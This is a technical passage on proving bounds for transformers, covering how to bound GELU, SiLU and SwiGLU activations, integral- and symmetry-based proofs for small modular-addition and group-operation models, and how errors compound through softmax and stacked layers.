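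A short literature search found no compact proof for a trained transformer with LayerNorm, a case Gross and colleagues left to future work. It also found no proved accuracy bound over a whole input set for such a model. There therefore appear to be no published results showing how tight the bounds above are on trained weights.

Gross and colleagues announced a follow-up on one-layer transformers with a ReLU MLP, trained on modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies how the MLP in such models works. It criticises earlier work for describing a network without attention by running it on every input, because the resulting description is as large as the function itself and the method isn't feasible for larger input sizes. A table of exact scales has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The table is correct, but its size grows with the number of tokens times the number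 of positions, and it doesn't explain why the scales have the values they do.

The closest published guarantees are the certificates for GPT-2 Small by Zhang and colleagues, which apply to small neighbourhoods of single inputs. One of their tests uses 60 sentences that contain a repeated name and two first-layer heads that earlier research had identified as detectors of repeated tokens. They try to prove that a head's most attended position stays the same when every input coordinate changes by up to 0.0005. They can certify this on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. At 0.002, certification fails for both heads. According to Zhang and colleagues, perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token change, so each certificate covers only one real sentence. The finite-list method instead covers every token, but no vectors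 in between.

*BlockCert* (2025) works with TinyLlama, a small open language model. It replaces each block with a simpler one, certifies how closely the two agree, and combines the certificates using a theorem checked in the proof assistant Lean 4. The error bounds for the individual blocks come from measurements on a set of prompts, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for all inputs.

Other recent work removes the problem instead of solving it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, took all 25 LayerNorms out of a GPT-2-scale model before verifying a small circuit on 1,280 prompts. One of the verified properties is that the circuit's choice between candidate tokens survives small changes to the final residual vector. Without normalization, the choice $y$ survives every change of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate exactly when, for each competitor $t$,

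$$m_{y,t} > \epsilon\,\|u_y - u_t\|_1,$$

where $m_{y,t}$ is the lead of $y$ over $t$ and the vectors $u$ turn the residual vector into logits. A final LayerNorm would not have prevented this test, as long as no bias difference between the candidates remained. Its scale drops out, so the same condition applies once the vectors $u$ include the gain and the centring. The earlier LayerNorms would not have been a fundamental obstacle on a fixed list of prompts either. For a given prompt, each of their scales is a single number, and a proof in exact arithmetic could enclose it between two fractions that are as close together as necessary.

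## Bounding GELU and other smooth activations

An MLP applies its activation function separately to hundreds or thousands of numbers, so even a little slack in the bound for each neuron can add up and make the final bound useless. For ReLU, a proof can avoid this slack by treating inputs above and below zero as separate cases, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. GELU is curved, so splitting its input range tightens the bounds but never makes them exact.

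### The shape of GELU

The second derivative of $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$ is $\varphi(z)(2 - z^2)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. GELU is therefore convex for $|z| < \sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ and concave outside that range. Its minimum is about −0.170, at $z \approx -0.752$, so the outputs at the ends of an interval do not always bound the outputs inside it. On $[-2, 0]$, for example, the outputs at the ends are −0.046 and 0, and a verifier that used only these values would give a false lower bound.

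Since $\Phi(z) + \Phi(-z) = 1$, GELU is the sum of a linear part and a part that is the same for $z$ and $-z$:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = \frac z2 + z\left(\Phi(z) - \tfrac12\right).$$

ReLU splits in the same way, into $z/2 + |z|/2$. Several of the calculations below use this split.

### Chords and tangents by case

A linear relaxation needs one line above the curve and one below it. The valid lines depend on where the input range $[l, u]$ lies.

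| Input range | Line above | Line below |
|---|---|---|
| Within ±1.414 | Chord | Any tangent |
| Entirely above 1.414 or entirely below −1.414 | Any tangent | Chord |
| Contains zero and extends past 1.414 or −1.414 | Chord | A tangent that passes below both ends of the curve |
| On one side of zero, crossing 1.414 or −1.414 | Chord or tangent, depending on the ends | Tangent or chord, depending on the ends |

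In the third case the chord lies above the curve even though part of the curve is concave. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, $z\Phi(z) \le z\Phi(u)$ for $z$ between 0 and $u$, so this part of the curve lies below the line from the origin to its right end. Similarly, the part where $z$ is negative lies below the line from the origin to its left end. The chord passes above the origin, so it lies above both lines.

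The chord can fail as an upper bound in the last case. On $[1, 4]$ its value at 2 is about 1.894, but GELU(2) is about 1.954, so the verifier has to use a tangent instead.

On $[-2, 2]$, GELU lies between its chord, $0.5z + 0.9545$, and its tangent at zero, $0.5z$, a band 0.9545 wide. ReLU's band is 1 wide, so GELU is slightly easier to bound before any splitting. Splitting at zero makes the bounds on ReLU exact but leaves GELU in a band about 0.153 wide on each half, roughly a sixth of the original width.

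Further splits help most near zero, where GELU curves most. Splitting $[0, 2]$ at 1 gives bands 0.076 and 0.006 wide, while splitting it at 0.75 gives a better balance of 0.048 and 0.015.

### SiLU and gated units

SiLU, also called Swish, replaces $\Phi$ by the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z).$$

The same cases apply to SiLU, with different numbers. SiLU is convex for $|z|$ below about 2.40, and its minimum is about −0.278, near $z = -1.28$. On $[-2, 2]$ the band is 0.762 wide, and splitting at zero again reduces the width to about 0.153.

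Many recent language models use SiLU inside a gated unit called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit computes

$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two different linear functions of the same input. A linear verifier has to bound SiLU with lines and then the product with planes, as for queries and keys, and the two losses compound.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ both equal $x$, with $x$ in $[-2, 2]$. The two factors always have the same sign, so $g$ is never negative. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −3.52. Bounding SiLU by its chord and tangent and then using the first lower plane gives −4.64, which is looser. The best mixture of the two lower planes gives −2.05. A single split at $x = 0$ gives the exact minimum of 0, even with interval arithmetic, because the sign of each factor is then known. Splitting is harder in a trained unit, where $a$ and $b$ can change sign at different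 inputs.

### Replacing GELU by ReLU and an error

A proof may have a good way of handling ReLU, such as a division into cases. It can then replace GELU by ReLU and bound the difference,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{GELU}(z) = |z|\,\Phi(-|z|),$$

which always lies between 0 and about 0.170. Subtracting 0.085 from ReLU centres the error, so it is at most 0.085 in either direction. For inputs of size 3 or more, the difference is at most about 0.004, so it helps to use each neuron's own range. Once the sign of the input is known, this replacement gives a band 0.17 wide, compared with 0.153 for GELU's own lines on $[0, 2]$. It therefore loses little on wide ranges.

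The loss becomes serious when the next matrix adds up many neurons. If an output combines $n$ neurons with weights of $\pm1/\sqrt n$, half of them positive, the largest possible error is $0.085\sqrt n$.

| Neurons | Largest possible error in the output |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.68 |
| 512 | 1.92 |
| 3,072 (the MLP width of GPT-2 Small) | 4.71 |

If the neurons' inputs were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the actual error would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 at any width. The worst case requires every neuron with a weight of one sign to have an input near ±0.75, and every other neuron to have an input at zero or far from zero. A bound that treats the neurons separately must allow for this case, even if no input to the model comes close to producing it.

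SiLU and ReLU differ by at most 0.278, but a SwiGLU unit multiplies this difference by $b$. If $b$ can be as large as 10, the error from a single unit can reach 2.8.

### Listing the neuron inputs

If only finitely many vectors can enter the MLP, a proof can evaluate the activation on each of them, whatever the activation's shape. One example is a model that adds two numbers modulo 59, keeping the remainder after division by 59, and gives both numbers a fixed share of attention. It has $59^2 = 3{,}481$ possible inputs. With 512 neurons, the proof computes about 1.8 million activation values, then needs about 105 million multiplications to turn them into logits.

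A computer can do that easily, but it is brute force. As with LayerNorm, listing the possible inputs takes little compute only when the input depends on few tokens, for example in an MLP before any attention, whose input depends only on a single token and its position.

### Branch and bound for smooth functions

Branch and bound repeatedly splits the input ranges of neurons until the verifier has proved the property on every part. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends it from ReLU to functions such as GELU, sine and multiplication. The paper's method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international verification contest in 2023 and 2024.

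For ReLU, zero is the only sensible place to split. For a smooth function, GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides of the split. It precomputes these points for many ranges within $[-5, 5]$ and stores them in a table. Building the table for GELU took 82 seconds.

GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates how much each split would help, using linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input that the verifier stores during the first pass. The lower line for GELU is adjustable too. On $[-2, 2]$, any tangent at a point between about −1.18 and 1.18 is valid, and an optimizer picks the one that most improves the final bound. For products, GenBaB mixes the two valid planes with an adjustable coefficient, which gives the same family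 of bounds that Liu and colleagues later derived using a ReLU.

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested four-layer GELU networks on small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with each pixel perturbed by up to 1/255 of its range. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. The table shows how many of 100 remaining images were verified within a limit of 300 seconds per image.

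| Neurons per layer | No splitting | Basic splitting | With better choice of neuron | With better split points too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

The column without splitting already includes optimized tangents. Splitting nearly doubles the number verified in the two smaller networks, but in the largest one the refinements add nothing to basic splitting. On a convolutional GELU network with residual connections, GenBaB raised the number verified from 24 to 74. The gain depended heavily on the size of the perturbation. In four-layer networks with 100 neurons per layer, the number verified rose from 39 to 65 at 2/255, but only from 34 to 35 at 8/255. Proofs over a whole input set usually involve much wider ranges than these.

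The paper also includes small image transformers, whose MLPs use ReLU. On one of them, splitting raised the number of verified images from 3 to 72, out of 92 that an attack had not ruled out. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 70, so splitting the smooth operations as well added only two. The GELU networks are better evidence for the method because they have no ReLUs to split.

### Reading neurons as a numerical integral

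Branch and bound still treats the MLP's neurons separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross bound a group of neurons at once by showing that their sum approximates an integral with a known value.

They study one-layer transformers that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. Attention is fixed at one half for each number, so there is no softmax to bound. Most of the 512 neurons respond mainly to one frequency $k$, a multiple of $2\pi/59$. In the model they examine most closely there are four frequencies, with multiples 12, 18, 21 and 22. Up to scaling, the input to neuron $i$ is

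$$\tfrac12\cos(ka+\phi_i)+\tfrac12\cos(kb+\phi_i) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a-b)\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi_i\right).$$

The first factor is the same for every neuron with that frequency. Its absolute value factors out of ReLU, like the LayerNorm scale in the previous section. The rest depends on the neuron only through its phase $\phi_i$. The weight from the neuron to output $c$ is close to a multiple of $\cos(kc + 2\phi_i)$, so the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

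If the phases were spread continuously around the circle, the sum over neurons would become

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer, $a+b$ modulo 59. The real model has finitely many neurons, so Yip and colleagues treat each one as a rectangle under the curve. The rectangle's width is the neuron's weight, and its height is the neuron's activation times the output cosine.

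**The rectangles.** They first split ReLU into $z/2 + |z|/2$. The linear half integrates to zero, and a table can handle its actual contribution. For the other half, let

$$h(\phi) = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right|\cos(kc+2\phi).$$

The slope of $h$ is never more than 2 in size. If neuron $i$'s rectangle runs from $v_{i-1}$ to $v_i$, the total error is therefore at most

$$2\sum_i\int_{v_{i-1}}^{v_i}|x-\phi_i|\,dx.$$

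This sum doesn't contain $a$, $b$ or $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers every input and every output. The paper also gives a closed formula for the area, but the printed version swaps the cases where a rectangle does and doesn't contain its neuron's phase. This may be only a misprint, but code with the same swap would not compute a valid bound.

The second error arises because the output phase $\psi_i$ is not exactly $2\phi_i$. This error is at most $\sum_i w_i|\psi_i-2\phi_i|$, where $w_i$ is the width of the $i$th rectangle.

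The table divides the errors by the average size of the exact integral, which is about 0.85. A value of 1 or more would be vacuous.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, by brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved relative bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are informative, but 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors. Uneven spacing between the phases explains much of the gap. At frequency 12, the rectangles alone give an error bound of 0.59, before the paper tightens it using the fact that $h$ repeats every $\pi$. The average distance between neighbouring phases is 0.054, which suggests about 116 neurons. With even spacing and equal widths, the same bound would be about 0.17. In the trained model, excess width in one place partly cancels a shortage next to it, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to bound that effect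 efficiently.

Splitting off the linear half also matters. If the proof bounds the whole ReLU at once, the error bound at frequency 12 is 0.55, which is vacuous because it exceeds the average size of the integral, which drops to 0.42.

The proof's main advantage is its speed. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a slide deck from the same research group, compares proofs by how their running time grows. Here $p$ is the modulus and $n$ is the number of neurons. The last column ignores constant factors.

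| Approach | Growth | With $p = 59$, $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all the matrices | $p^2n + p^3$ | about 2 million |
| Run an idealised MLP, without noise, on every case | $pn$ | about 30,000 |
| Bound the integration error | $p + n$ | 571 |

The last row assumes the phases and widths are already known. Reading the weight matrices takes time proportional to the number of parameters, which is the target Yip and colleagues set for computing the whole bound.

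The pattern holds in many but not all other models. Of 151 models with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. These 100 models contained 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 82% of the pairs the actual errors were all below 0.1. For those pairs, the median error bound was 0.40, or 47% of the average integral.

None of this proves that a model adds correctly, because a relative error below 1 doesn't fix the order of the logits. At frequency 18, for instance, the absolute error bound is 0.41 for each output. If that were the only frequency, the bound would guarantee that the right answer has a higher logit than a wrong answer $c$ only when $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ is below about 0.38. The proof also leaves out the MLP's biases, the residual connection and each neuron's weaker frequencies. The weaker frequencies matter most when $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$ is close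 to zero, because the main term then almost vanishes and a component at twice the frequency helps give the right answer the highest logit.

### Would the integral work with GELU?

Yip and colleagues test only ReLU models, but part of their argument is more general. Let $A$ be the size of the oscillation that enters a neuron. After a change of variable, the integral for GELU is

$$\cos\!\big(k(a+b-c)\big)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{GELU}(A\cos\theta)\cos 2\theta\,d\theta.$$

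An appendix of *Modular addition without black-boxes* derives this form for any activation that is symmetric and even in the two inputs, as this one is. It then claims that the correct answer gets the largest logit whenever the activation is non-negative. That condition is not sufficient, because $1-\cos2\theta$ is never negative but makes the integral negative. GELU also doesn't satisfy the condition.

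A short argument that is not in the paper shows that the conclusion still holds for GELU, which is the sum of $z/2$ and $z(\Phi(z)-\frac12)$. The linear term integrates to zero as before. When $z = A\cos\theta$, the second term grows with $\cos^2\theta$. The factor $\cos2\theta$ also grows with $\cos^2\theta$ and averages to zero, so the integral of their product is positive. The right answer therefore gets the largest value for every nonzero $A$. The same argument works for SiLU.

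The size of the integral changes, however.

| Size of oscillation $A$ | Integral with ReLU | Integral with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.535 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.473 |

Doubling $A$ doubles the integral with ReLU, but with GELU it roughly quadruples the integral when $A$ is small. Since $A$ contains the factor $\cos(k(a-b)/2)$, the main term would contribute even less for input pairs where this factor is small than it does in a ReLU model.

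A larger obstacle is that trained neurons with the same frequency can have oscillations of different sizes. For ReLU, the proof includes the size in each rectangle's width, so all the heights come from one curve. GELU gives a differently shaped curve for each size. A proof could group neurons with similar oscillation sizes and use a separate integral for each group, but each group would have fewer rectangles and a looser error bound.

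Writing GELU as ReLU plus an error term would avoid the grouping. In the idealised integral, a centred error of 0.085 can change the result by up to 0.34, since $|\cos|$ integrates to 4 over a full circle. This bound is about half of the ReLU integral at $A = 1$, where the true change is only 0.13, and about 5% of it at $A = 10$.

GELU's smoothness could be an advantage, since the error of a rectangle sum over evenly spaced points shrinks much faster for a smooth periodic function than for one with a kink. But the existing proof would not benefit, because trained phases are not evenly spaced and the proof uses only a bound on the slope. It is only a conjecture that networks trained with GELU use such an integral. More generally, Topos Institute lists it as an open question when the limit of infinitely many neurons gives a non-vacuous bound.

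### Using symmetry to check one input

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) avoid bounding the activation over a range. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and learn to combine two elements of a finite group, a set with an operation that can always be undone. The main example is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation applies one rearrangement after another.

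Their proof builds an idealised copy of the network whose neurons follow an exact symmetric pattern. Changing the inputs only permutes the copy's neurons, so the right answer leads by the same margin on every input, and one run is enough to compute it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the copy's for each pair of inputs, and counts the pairs for which this distance is smaller than the margin. If the proposed pattern is wrong, the distance is large and the accuracy bound falls but remains valid.

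The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 trained networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The bound was 0% for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these do depart from the pattern, because some neurons are missing or don't share a common direction. They speculate that the networks with missing neurons approximate the full sum by a numerical integral. A proof based on an earlier explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% for every network.

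The symmetry argument should carry over to GELU more easily than the integral does, because permuting the neurons leaves their sum unchanged for any activation function. But in the trained networks, several neurons of different sizes often share one role in the pattern. With ReLU, their contributions add up as if they were a single neuron, but with GELU their responses would differ in shape, so the idealised copy would have to match their sizes as well. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

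## How errors combine when components are chained

In a full proof, the error from one component becomes part of the input to the next. Small errors in the weight matrices cause errors in the attention scores, then in the attention weights, and then in the logits or another layer. A proof that bounds only the size of each error must allow for the errors reinforcing each other at every step.

### From scores to attention weights

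Suppose each score $s_i$ changes by some amount $d_i$ between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The new attention weights are

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,e^{d_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{d_j}}.$$

The factor $e^{d_i}$ lies between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^{\delta}$, and so does the denominator, which is a weighted average of such factors. Each weight therefore changes by a factor between $e^{-2\delta}$ and $e^{2\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.1$, no weight can grow by more than about 22%.

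That bound is useful for small weights. To bound the head's output, it is better to look at the total change. Let $a$ be the combined weight of the positions that gain attention. They gain most when all their scores rise by $\delta$ and all the others fall by $\delta$, which multiplies the odds $a/(1-a)$ by $e^{2\delta}$:

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^{2\delta}}{1-a+a\,e^{2\delta}}.$$

The gain $a'-a$ is largest when $a$ and $a'$ lie equally far from one half, at $a = 1/(1+e^{\delta})$, where it equals $\tanh(\delta/2)$. The other positions lose the same amount, so

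$$\sum_i |w_i'-w_i| \;\le\; 2\tanh(\delta/2).$$

This is about $\delta$ for small $\delta$, and it doesn't depend on the number of positions. If the values are known exactly, the head's output moves by at most $\tanh(\delta/2)$ times the difference between the largest and smallest values.

For very small changes, Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, proves an exact result for given attention weights. The largest possible total change is $\theta\delta$, with

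$$\theta = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,(1-p(S)),$$

where $p(S)$ is the combined weight of a set $S$ of positions. The odds formula agrees with this, since $a'-a$ is about $2\delta a(1-a)$ when $\delta$ is small.

The factor $\theta$ is close to 1 whenever some set of positions holds about half of the attention. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 give exactly 1, although they are far from uniform. The factor is small only when a single position dominates. If the top weight $p$ is at least one half, then $\theta = 4p(1-p)$. In the Max-of-4 example with one maximum and three copies of a lower token, $\theta$ is 0.995 when the lower token is one step below the maximum and 0.024 when it is five steps below.

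Emadi also measured attention in three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters during early training. The average top weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median lower bound on $\theta$ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. However, some rows of the middle layer became much less sensitive, with top weights approaching 0.9. The runs covered only 2,000 training updates, so fully trained models may differ.

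Multiplying $\theta$ by a large $\delta$ doesn't give a valid bound, because $\theta$ changes as the scores move. With a top weight of 0.99 and $\delta = 1$, the product is 0.040, but by the odds formula the total change can reach 0.119. That is still far below the general limit of 0.924.

### Why small matrix errors become large score errors

The score table of a Max-of-K model is a product of four matrices: the embeddings on the query side, $Q$, the transpose of $K$, and the embeddings on the key side. If a proof replaces two factors $A+E$ and $B+F$ by their main parts $A$ and $B$, the error is

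$$(A+E)(B+F) - AB = AF + EB + EF.$$

A small error $F$ gets multiplied by all of $A$. With single numbers, if two factors of 100 are each off by 0.1, their product is off by about 20.

A single pattern dominates the score table. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this pattern's singular value, which measures its strength, is about 7,440, and the next pattern's is about 15. The first pattern alone is a rank-one matrix, a column times a row, so each of its scores is a query number times a key number.

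To use this pattern without computing the whole table, Gross and colleagues split each of the four matrices into one or two rank-one parts and a remainder. Multiplying out gives 36 products. In 35 of them, at least one factor has rank one, so the proof can calculate them exactly with little computation. That removes the large cross terms. The last product contains only the four remainders, whose entries look like random noise.

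The true contribution of this product is small, but finding that out requires multiplying the matrices. Each entry of a matrix product sums 32 terms. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times a typical term. A bound that ignores the signs has to allow for a sum up to 32 times a typical term, which is looser by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$. Over three multiplications, ignoring the signs can loosen the bound by a factor of about $32^{1.5} \approx 180$.

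### The max row-diff trick

Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the proof needs to bound differences within a row of the error matrix. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$, Gross and colleagues use

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{k,i}-B_{k,j}).$$

For example, let $a = (1,-1)$ and let $B$ have the rows $(10, 11)$ and $(20, 22)$. The product $aB$ is $(-10,-11)$, whose entries differ by 1. The entries differ by 1 in the first row of $B$ and by 2 in the second, so the bound is 3. A bound based on the sizes of the entries would allow a difference of 66, because it would count the large constant part of each row, which has little effect on the differences.

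The proof computes the largest difference in each row of $B$ once and reuses it for every row $a$ of the left-hand matrix, which avoids the full matrix multiplication. For a longer product, it can do this recursively, starting with the row differences of the last matrix and multiplying by the absolute values of each earlier matrix in turn, from right to left. This takes time proportional to the number of parameters, but each step discards the signs of another matrix's entries.

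The table compares ways of bounding the product of the four remainders. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Gross and colleagues' appendix gives the errors before the model divides its scores by $\sqrt{32}$, and slides from Topos Institute list four of the same numbers, rounded and without units. The third column gives the errors after the division. The last column applies the $2\tanh(\delta/2)$ bound with $\delta$ equal to half the error in the difference, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax.

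| Method | Error before division | Error in score differences | Largest total change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Multiply into two factors, then max row-diff | 5.67 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors | 43 | 7.6 | 1.91 |
| Recursive max row-diff | 97.06 | 17.2 | 2.00 |
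| Frobenius norms of the four factors | 2,732 | 483 | 2.00 |

The recursive bound is 52 times the true error. A total change of 2 means that all the attention could move elsewhere, so the last two bounds don't constrain attention on their own. The recursive bound is still useful in some cases, because the maximum's lead can be larger than the error. In this model the score rises by about 1.22 per step in token size, so an error of 17.2 equals about 14 steps. The proof can show that a token gets less attention than the maximum only if the token is more than 14 steps below it.

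### The effect on certified accuracy

The sub-cubic proof subtracts the error bound from the maximum's lead before computing attention weights. It can also apply the max row-diff trick to the direct path. The table gives average results over the 151 Max-of-4 models. The last column gives the uniform gap that would keep the same share of inputs for each accuracy.

| Circuits the proof doesn't multiply out | Certified accuracy | Equivalent gap |
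|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline sub-cubic proof) | 0.702 | 6.4 |
| QK, by the two-factor method (low-rank QK) | 0.675 | 7.0 |
| Direct path | 0.633 | 7.9 |
| QK by the two-factor method, and direct path | 0.610 | 8.4 |
| QK, by the recursive method (quadratic QK) | 0.316 | 17.0 |
| QK by the recursive method, and direct path | 0.283 | 18.3 |

The two-factor method uses up less than one step of gap, about as much as an error of 1.00 should, while the recursive method uses up about ten. The choice of bound matters even more for the direct path. A version that uses only singular values certifies just 0.00034% of inputs, or about 57 sequences. These are probably sequences with four copies of the same token, which the proof checks exactly.

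None of these versions saves much computation on Max-of-4. They all take $2^{21}$ or $2^{22}$ operations, partly because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying it out. The savings would matter with a larger vocabulary, such as GPT-2 Small's. At that model's vocabulary size and width, the largest term in the operation count for the score table would be about $2\times10^{12}$ for multiplying everything out, $3\times10^{10}$ for the two-factor method and $4\times10^{7}$ for the recursive one.

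Models whose score table is closer to rank one tend to get better bounds from the same type of proof. In the clearest case, the ratio of the first two singular values explains about 41% of the variation in the bound.

### What a second layer receives

In a one-layer model, only the output at the last position matters, and all the scores come from a table. A second layer also depends on the first layer's output at earlier positions. There are too many possible output vectors to list, as with a LayerNorm after attention, so a compact proof has to describe them by ranges.

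Using a separate range for each position again loses useful information. If an error shifts all the second layer's keys by the same vector, the attention weights don't change, but a proof that uses separate ranges has to allow for keys moving in opposite directions.

A simple calculation shows how fast the errors can grow. Suppose the values in each layer differ by up to 10, the scores in the first layer are off by at most 0.01, and an error in a layer's output causes an error twice as large in the next layer's scores. The calculation ignores errors in the values.

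| Layer | Error in scores | Possible error in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

By the fourth layer, the possible error covers the full range of values. It would stop growing if one position in each layer held 99% of the attention. A score error of 0.10 would then cause an output error of 0.02, which would cause a score error of 0.04 in the next layer. But attention can pass on errors in the values at full size, because if every value is off by 1 in the same direction, so is their average.

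Bounds on a whole layer's sensitivity multiply in the same way. For a layer that normalizes before attention and before the MLP, Emadi bounds the factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input by

$$(1 + L_{\mathrm{LN}}L_{\mathrm{att}})(1 + L_{\mathrm{LN}}L_{\mathrm{MLP}}),$$

where each $L$ is the corresponding factor for one component. If attention and the MLP magnify nothing, so that their factors are 1, and LayerNorm has its worst-case factor of 316, the bound is about 100,000 per layer and $10^{60}$ over twelve layers. Even with a LayerNorm factor of 1, it is 4 per layer and about 17 million over twelve.

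The true sensitivity can be far lower than the product of the layers' separate bounds, because layers can undo each other's changes. One of Emadi's examples is a chain that alternately multiplies a number by $1+a$ and $1-a$. With $a = 0.5$, twelve steps shrink an error to 18% of its size. A bound based only on the fact that each step changes the number by at most half allows the error to grow by a factor of 130.

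Verifiers show the same pattern in practice. As a transformer grows from one layer to three, the radii that Shi and colleagues certify on Yelp shrink by a factor of about 660 per added layer with interval bounds, but only about 2.6 with linear bounds. The radii shrink less with linear bounds because these let errors with a common source partly cancel.

### Typical-case arguments

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. They suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about the typical case, and cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022). That paper's approach is to treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, then correct the estimate. *Research update*, a later post from the same line of research, describes a heuristic estimator as an efficient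 program that forms a "subjective expected value" of a quantity.

The four remainder matrices give a small test of this idea. In the worst case, the norm of their product could be as large as the product of their Frobenius norms, which is 1,932. If their entries were independent and random, each of the three multiplications would reduce the expected size by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, giving an estimate of about 10.7. The actual norm is about 12, so this estimate, which uses only the four norms and the matrix size, is about 11% too low. The worst-case limit is about 160 times the actual norm.

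The remainders aren't purely random. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random ones, the largest row difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. The errors are larger for large tokens, possibly because large maxima in the training data tend to have a wider gap below them, so noise there does less harm. An accuracy figure based on the random value would probably be close to the true sub-cubic bound, but it would not be a guaranteed lower bound.

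The guarantee no longer holds because a trained model's weights are fixed numbers. Four matrices with the same norms but aligned entries would get the same estimate of 10.7, even if their product were a hundred times larger. The earlier Chernoff bound avoids this problem because it assumes independence only between input tokens.

A heuristic estimate that comes without a proof also has to be compared with ordinary testing. Running a Max-of-4 model on 10,000 random inputs measures its accuracy to within about 0.03 percentage points (one standard error), far more precisely than any compact proof so far. Testing fails when a behavior is so rare that it never appears in the sample. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* is motivated by the problem of estimating how often a model would act catastrophically. The center, which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to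 make such estimates from a network's structure. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of its work, the center conjectures that an algorithm of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling.

The evidence so far comes from untrained networks. In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates of the average output of randomly initialized ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The method passes summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that it alternates exact calculations with simplifications that keep the amount of information from growing exponentially. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the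 computation. Accuracy here means average squared error, so an individual estimate can be too high or too low by an unknown amount. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* leaves trained networks to further research, and independence is most plausible when the weights are random.

As a compromise, the verifier can estimate the size of the product using random vectors. Multiplying the four remainders by a random vector takes time proportional to the number of parameters, and the average squared length of the results estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the product. With 44 vectors of independent normal entries, the chance that the estimated norm is less than half the true one is below one in a million, whatever the weights are. Doubling an estimate of 12 would bound the error in score differences by about 6.0, compared with 17.2 for the recursive method. The result is not strictly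 a proof, but its only uncertainty comes from the verifier's random choices. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, this saves little work, because multiplying by 64 fixed vectors gives the whole matrix. With 50,000 tokens, using 44 random vectors would take about a thousandth as much work as computing the whole matrix.

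## Changing the model so that it is easier to bound

People who train their own models can swap hard-to-bound operations for easier ones. For example, they can drop the variance from LayerNorm, as Shi and colleagues did, or train with ReLU instead of GELU.

The theorem is then about the changed model. If the changed model is right on at least a share $b$ of inputs, and the two models give different answers on at most a share $\eta$, then the original is right on at least $b - \eta$. But proving a limit on $\eta$ usually means bounding the original model, including the operation that the change was meant to avoid. This can work if the difference is small and simple, like the gap of at most 0.17 between ReLU and GELU on a single neuron. Otherwise the guarantee is useful only if people use the changed model.

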